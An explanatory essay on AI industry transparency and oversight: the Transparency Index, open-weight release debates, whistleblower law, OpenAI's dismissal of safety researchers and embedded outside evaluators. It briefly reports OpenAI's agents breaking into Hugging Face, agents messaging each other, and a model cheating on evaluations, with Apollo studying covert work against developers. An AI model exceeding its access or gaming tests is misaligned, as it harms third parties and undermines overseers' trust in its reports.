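The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose, with one point available for each of 100 indicators. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release.

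| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Asked companies to submit reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers compiled the other six |

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, partly because the test was harder. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. Companies also became less cooperative. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. A few stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

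Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

Companies that release weights averaged about 50 points, against 35 for the others. But IBM's 95 and AI21 Labs' 66 account for this lead. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, scored 32, 31 and 26, all below the average for companies that don't release weights. No company, open or closed, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

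The 2024 edition of the Index is some of the best evidence that public scoring can change what companies do. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each because the researchers had asked for it and were going to score the answers. Much of it was easy to provide. Several companies, for instance, clarified that they did not use human labor to create training data. The Index also scores disclosure rather than good conduct, so a company could raise its score a lot without making its models safer.

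Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle in 2025, which fits this explanation. Anthropic did so without submitting a report.

### How OpenAI and Meta changed course

At its founding in 2015, OpenAI promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish their work. Its certificate of incorporation committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk in January 2016 that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

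In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model, fearing misuse. It released that version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller ones. It sold access to the next model, GPT-3, without releasing the weights. In 2023 its technical report on GPT-4 omitted even the model's size, citing competition as well as safety. A company that profits from secrecy will tend to find the safety case for it convincing, so it's hard to know how much each reason mattered.

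Competition later pushed OpenAI back toward openness. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In October it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models for classifying harmful content. OpenAI did not release the training data for gpt-oss.

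Altman had postponed the August release for more safety tests because weights, once released, "can't be pulled back". OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the "High" threshold in the company's safety framework. Every lab should run this kind of test before releasing weights, since some users will try to remove the safeguards.

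Meta moved away from open releases. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source the path forward for AI, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganized labs, was closed, which worried developers who had built products on Llama.

Meta has since partly reversed this decision. It released Muse Glimmer, which it describes as an open-weight model for "local agents", assistants that run on the user's own computer. Meta trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, and an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 was due to follow, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Verdict reports that Meta says it assessed Glimmer for open release under its own safety framework. Meta therefore now decides model by model whether to release weights, and no outside body can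 require it to open a model or keep one closed.

### The case for releasing weights, and the case against

Open weights make users less dependent on a few companies. A user with a copy of the weights doesn't have to worry that the lab will raise the price, ban the account or quietly change the model. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after safeguards on American models had blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteer programmers need the same tools as large companies, and says its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws by mid-August.

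However, open weights give criminals the same tools on the same day as everyone else. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to trusted organizations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had similarly capable models. A lab that discovers a dangerous weakness in a model it hosts can add a filter or turn the model off. But Z.ai has acknowledged that it can't control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights are public.

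The damage a release does depends on what attackers already have, so the first open model that can reliably break into well-defended systems would matter a great deal and the tenth very little. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites joint American and British tests in July, in which Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20.

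That evidence is already out of date. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of building cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to fix their software before a new hacking ability becomes available to everyone.

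Releasing weights seems worthwhile for most models well behind the leaders, because the benefits are large and attackers gain little. The case for release is much weaker when a model would be the most dangerous one anybody can download. GLM-5.3 was probably too capable to release with safeguards that simple techniques could defeat, although stronger safeguards would only have slowed people willing to remove them.

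Openness constrains labs less than its supporters often suggest. Outsiders found problems within days at Meta and xAI, and within about a month at Z.ai. xAI changed Grok's prompts, and the criticism of Llama 4 probably contributed to Meta's reorganization. But none of the three labs is known to have delayed or given up a profitable release because of what outsiders found. A lab that dislikes being inspected can also keep its next model closed, as Meta did.

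Inspection would have more effect if it happened earlier. Z.ai's two-week delay was shorter than the 22 days between GLM-5.2's release and the end of CAISI's tests. A lab that wanted outside findings to influence a release would have to give testers the weights at least a month before launch and decide in advance which results would stop the launch.

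## Scrutiny by employees, outside evaluators and campaign groups

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in were in OpenAI's logs and internal messages, which only its staff could see. Directors, regulators and reporters rely on those employees, or on outsiders the company lets in, to warn them about such problems in time to act.

Employees have good reasons to keep quiet. They sign confidentiality agreements, hold equity that a scandal could devalue, and may need a reference from the people they would be accusing. Much of the detail about why OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 came out at least two years later, and only because a lawsuit forced insiders to testify.

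### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's staff held equity as units that entitled them to a share of future profits. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so staff could cash in their units mainly through sales the company organized.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticize the company. The promise lasted for life, and employees could not disclose that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, risked losing vested equity, which was pay for work already done. OpenAI could also bar former employees from its share sales, leaving them with equity they couldn't sell. In two cases that Vox examined, the offer of the agreement expired after seven days.

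Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement clause. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Very few people would give up that much to keep the right to criticize a former employer. The clause also made other former employees' silence uninformative, since they could have been either satisfied or afraid to speak.

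The day after Piper's first story, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that the company had been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested units. The signatures don't prove that he knew about the clause, because executives often sign documents they have barely read. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

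Publicity almost certainly changed what OpenAI did. Even if the company was already preparing new paperwork, it had no particular reason, without publicity, to write to people who had left years earlier and release them from the old terms. Dropping the clause mattered even if OpenAI had never used it, because the threat alone could keep former employees quiet. Under the old terms, the twelve former employees who filed a brief in Musk's case in April 2025 could have lost their equity.

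The pressure worked unusually fast, for reasons that rarely apply to safety decisions. Vox had documents that established the main facts, and every current employee could see that the clause would one day apply to them. Dropping the clause also didn't reduce OpenAI's revenue or delay any product.

### The right to warn, and what the law now protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed anonymously. They asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts. Their most ambitious request was that labs not punish employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

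The signatories argued that existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but that much of what worried them was legal. In 2024, an employee who saw a lab cut a safety test from three weeks to three days might have had no legal violation to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It bars companies from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors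 every quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protections probably don't cover an engineer who maintains servers and notices agents exchanging messages, because managing AI risk is not her job. But SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework, so California's general whistleblower law should protect her if she reports a violation. Neither law protects her if she goes to a newspaper or an outside evaluator instead.

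European law goes further. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects some disclosures to the press, for instance when an employee has told the authorities and they did nothing, but a researcher in San Francisco generally can't rely on it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The Journal later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not disclose what the information was or who received it.

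The researchers replied with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's other oversight bodies. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator. He objected that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published its findings in August with Redwood Research, another research nonprofit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for both evaluators.

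Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

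Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a real confidentiality rule because she thinks an evaluator needs to see the information, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell whether this was ordinary discipline or retaliation without knowing what the three shared, whether METR was already entitled to see it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing before. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing individual employees.

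OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, and that he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

SB 53 probably doesn't protect Korbak if he lost his job for what he told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. This is a serious gap in the law, given how much labs now promise to rely on outside evaluators.

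Neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the rest of the Foundation's board is publicly known to have answered the letter. The committee would be well placed to investigate. It could hire an outside law firm, as OpenAI's board did after Altman's dismissal, and publish a short finding on whether the three gave METR anything it should not have had.

The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had made people less willing to disagree openly, which OpenAI used to encourage. The effect on their colleagues could be large even if OpenAI was right. An engineer with $4 million of unvested equity who sees a 5% chance of being fired for answering an evaluator's question faces an expected loss of $200,000, which she can avoid by replying that she would need to check.

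### Assessors inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Some got more than 20 working days and others less than a week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs a model.

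Evaluators also depended on the lab for permission to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its write-up. Participating companies also approved which non-public information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator in this position might soften its conclusions to keep its access. However, the approval requirement didn't stop METR from reporting that Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software.

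In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to let evaluators work inside the company, Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. On November 16 OpenAI announced its first four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the main source for the table, except for the Transluce row.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
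| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
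| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

**Scope and access.** OpenAI and each assessor agree in advance on what will be assessed. Depending on the project, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and the records of monitoring systems. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

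Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

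A list of approved contacts may have one advantage after the October dismissals, because the employees on it know OpenAI has given them permission to talk. But management often doesn't think to list the employees who have bad news about a project.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it goes first to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is potentially the most useful term in any of the agreements, because the committee otherwise relies on management for most of what it knows.

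OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for ten days in October. If Apollo has access to the logs, it can look for the gap and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may never learn about the ten days.

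Transluce is under a stricter limit, as it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so if Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, the committee would find out but the public would not. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to hide how its unreleased models work, but it could do so by redacting technical details.

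OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A grace period makes less sense for a finding about management, such as a skipped test, which attackers can't use.

Goodfire's role is the least independent of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. But Goodfire doesn't seem desperate to please OpenAI, since it reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion.

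Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilots fall short of it, but welcomes them as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. His assessment is about right, since OpenAI has agreed to let critics publish conclusions it may dislike but has kept control over nearly everything they can see. It probably would not have agreed even to this without Anthropic's earlier pledge and the embarrassment over Hugging Face. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether the narrow terms were a cautious start or the most OpenAI would allow.

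### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic gave METR more access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

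Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. As written, the arrangement is much closer to an employee's access than any of OpenAI's pilots.

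According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does. It also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own its equity. The criteria fit METR better than they fit Accenture, a consulting firm that is also an Anthropic partner. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's models, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A levy on all large labs, paid into a fund that an outside body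 distributes, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest.

METR's early work shows that outside evaluators with access to a lab can produce uncomfortable findings. In November, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. NPR reports that the findings alarmed some people in the field, who called for new regulation of AI systems that build their successors. There is no public sign that Anthropic slowed down because of the report.

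None of these evaluators can order a lab to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. To address this, a lab could decide in advance who must respond to a serious finding and how quickly. For example, it could agree to keep training paused until its directors have answered any written warning from an evaluator.

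### Campaign groups and OpenAI's subpoenas

Campaign groups have no inside access, so they mostly collect what courts, reporters and former employees have already disclosed. This can still be useful. The *OpenAI Report Card* uses documents from *Musk v. Altman* to show that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before OpenAI goes public.

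Regulators, unlike campaign groups, can compel AI companies to disclose information. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their safety incidents and safeguards, as part of a wider investigation into whether AI companies put consumers at risk.

In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Several of the nonprofits had opposed the restructuring.

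Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena at home while he and his wife were having dinner. The subpoena was for his private messages about SB 53, a bill that Encode supported and that had not yet become law. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring. He later found that insurers would not cover the group.

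Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and Kwon argued that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding groups that sided with a competitor. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was funding other critics, since he had donated to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. But OpenAI also asked for a list of every reporter a group had spoken to and for its messages about a state bill. Those requests weren't needed to find out about funding, and they went well beyond the explanation OpenAI gave. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

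The subpoenas did not silence their main targets. Lawyers from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology were among those who signed Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI's restructuring commitments in September 2026. But Encode had only about three full-time employees when OpenAI demanded its messages, and a few weeks of legal work is a heavy burden for a group that size. A small charity considering criticizing OpenAI for the first time could easily have decided to work on something else without anyone outside it knowing.
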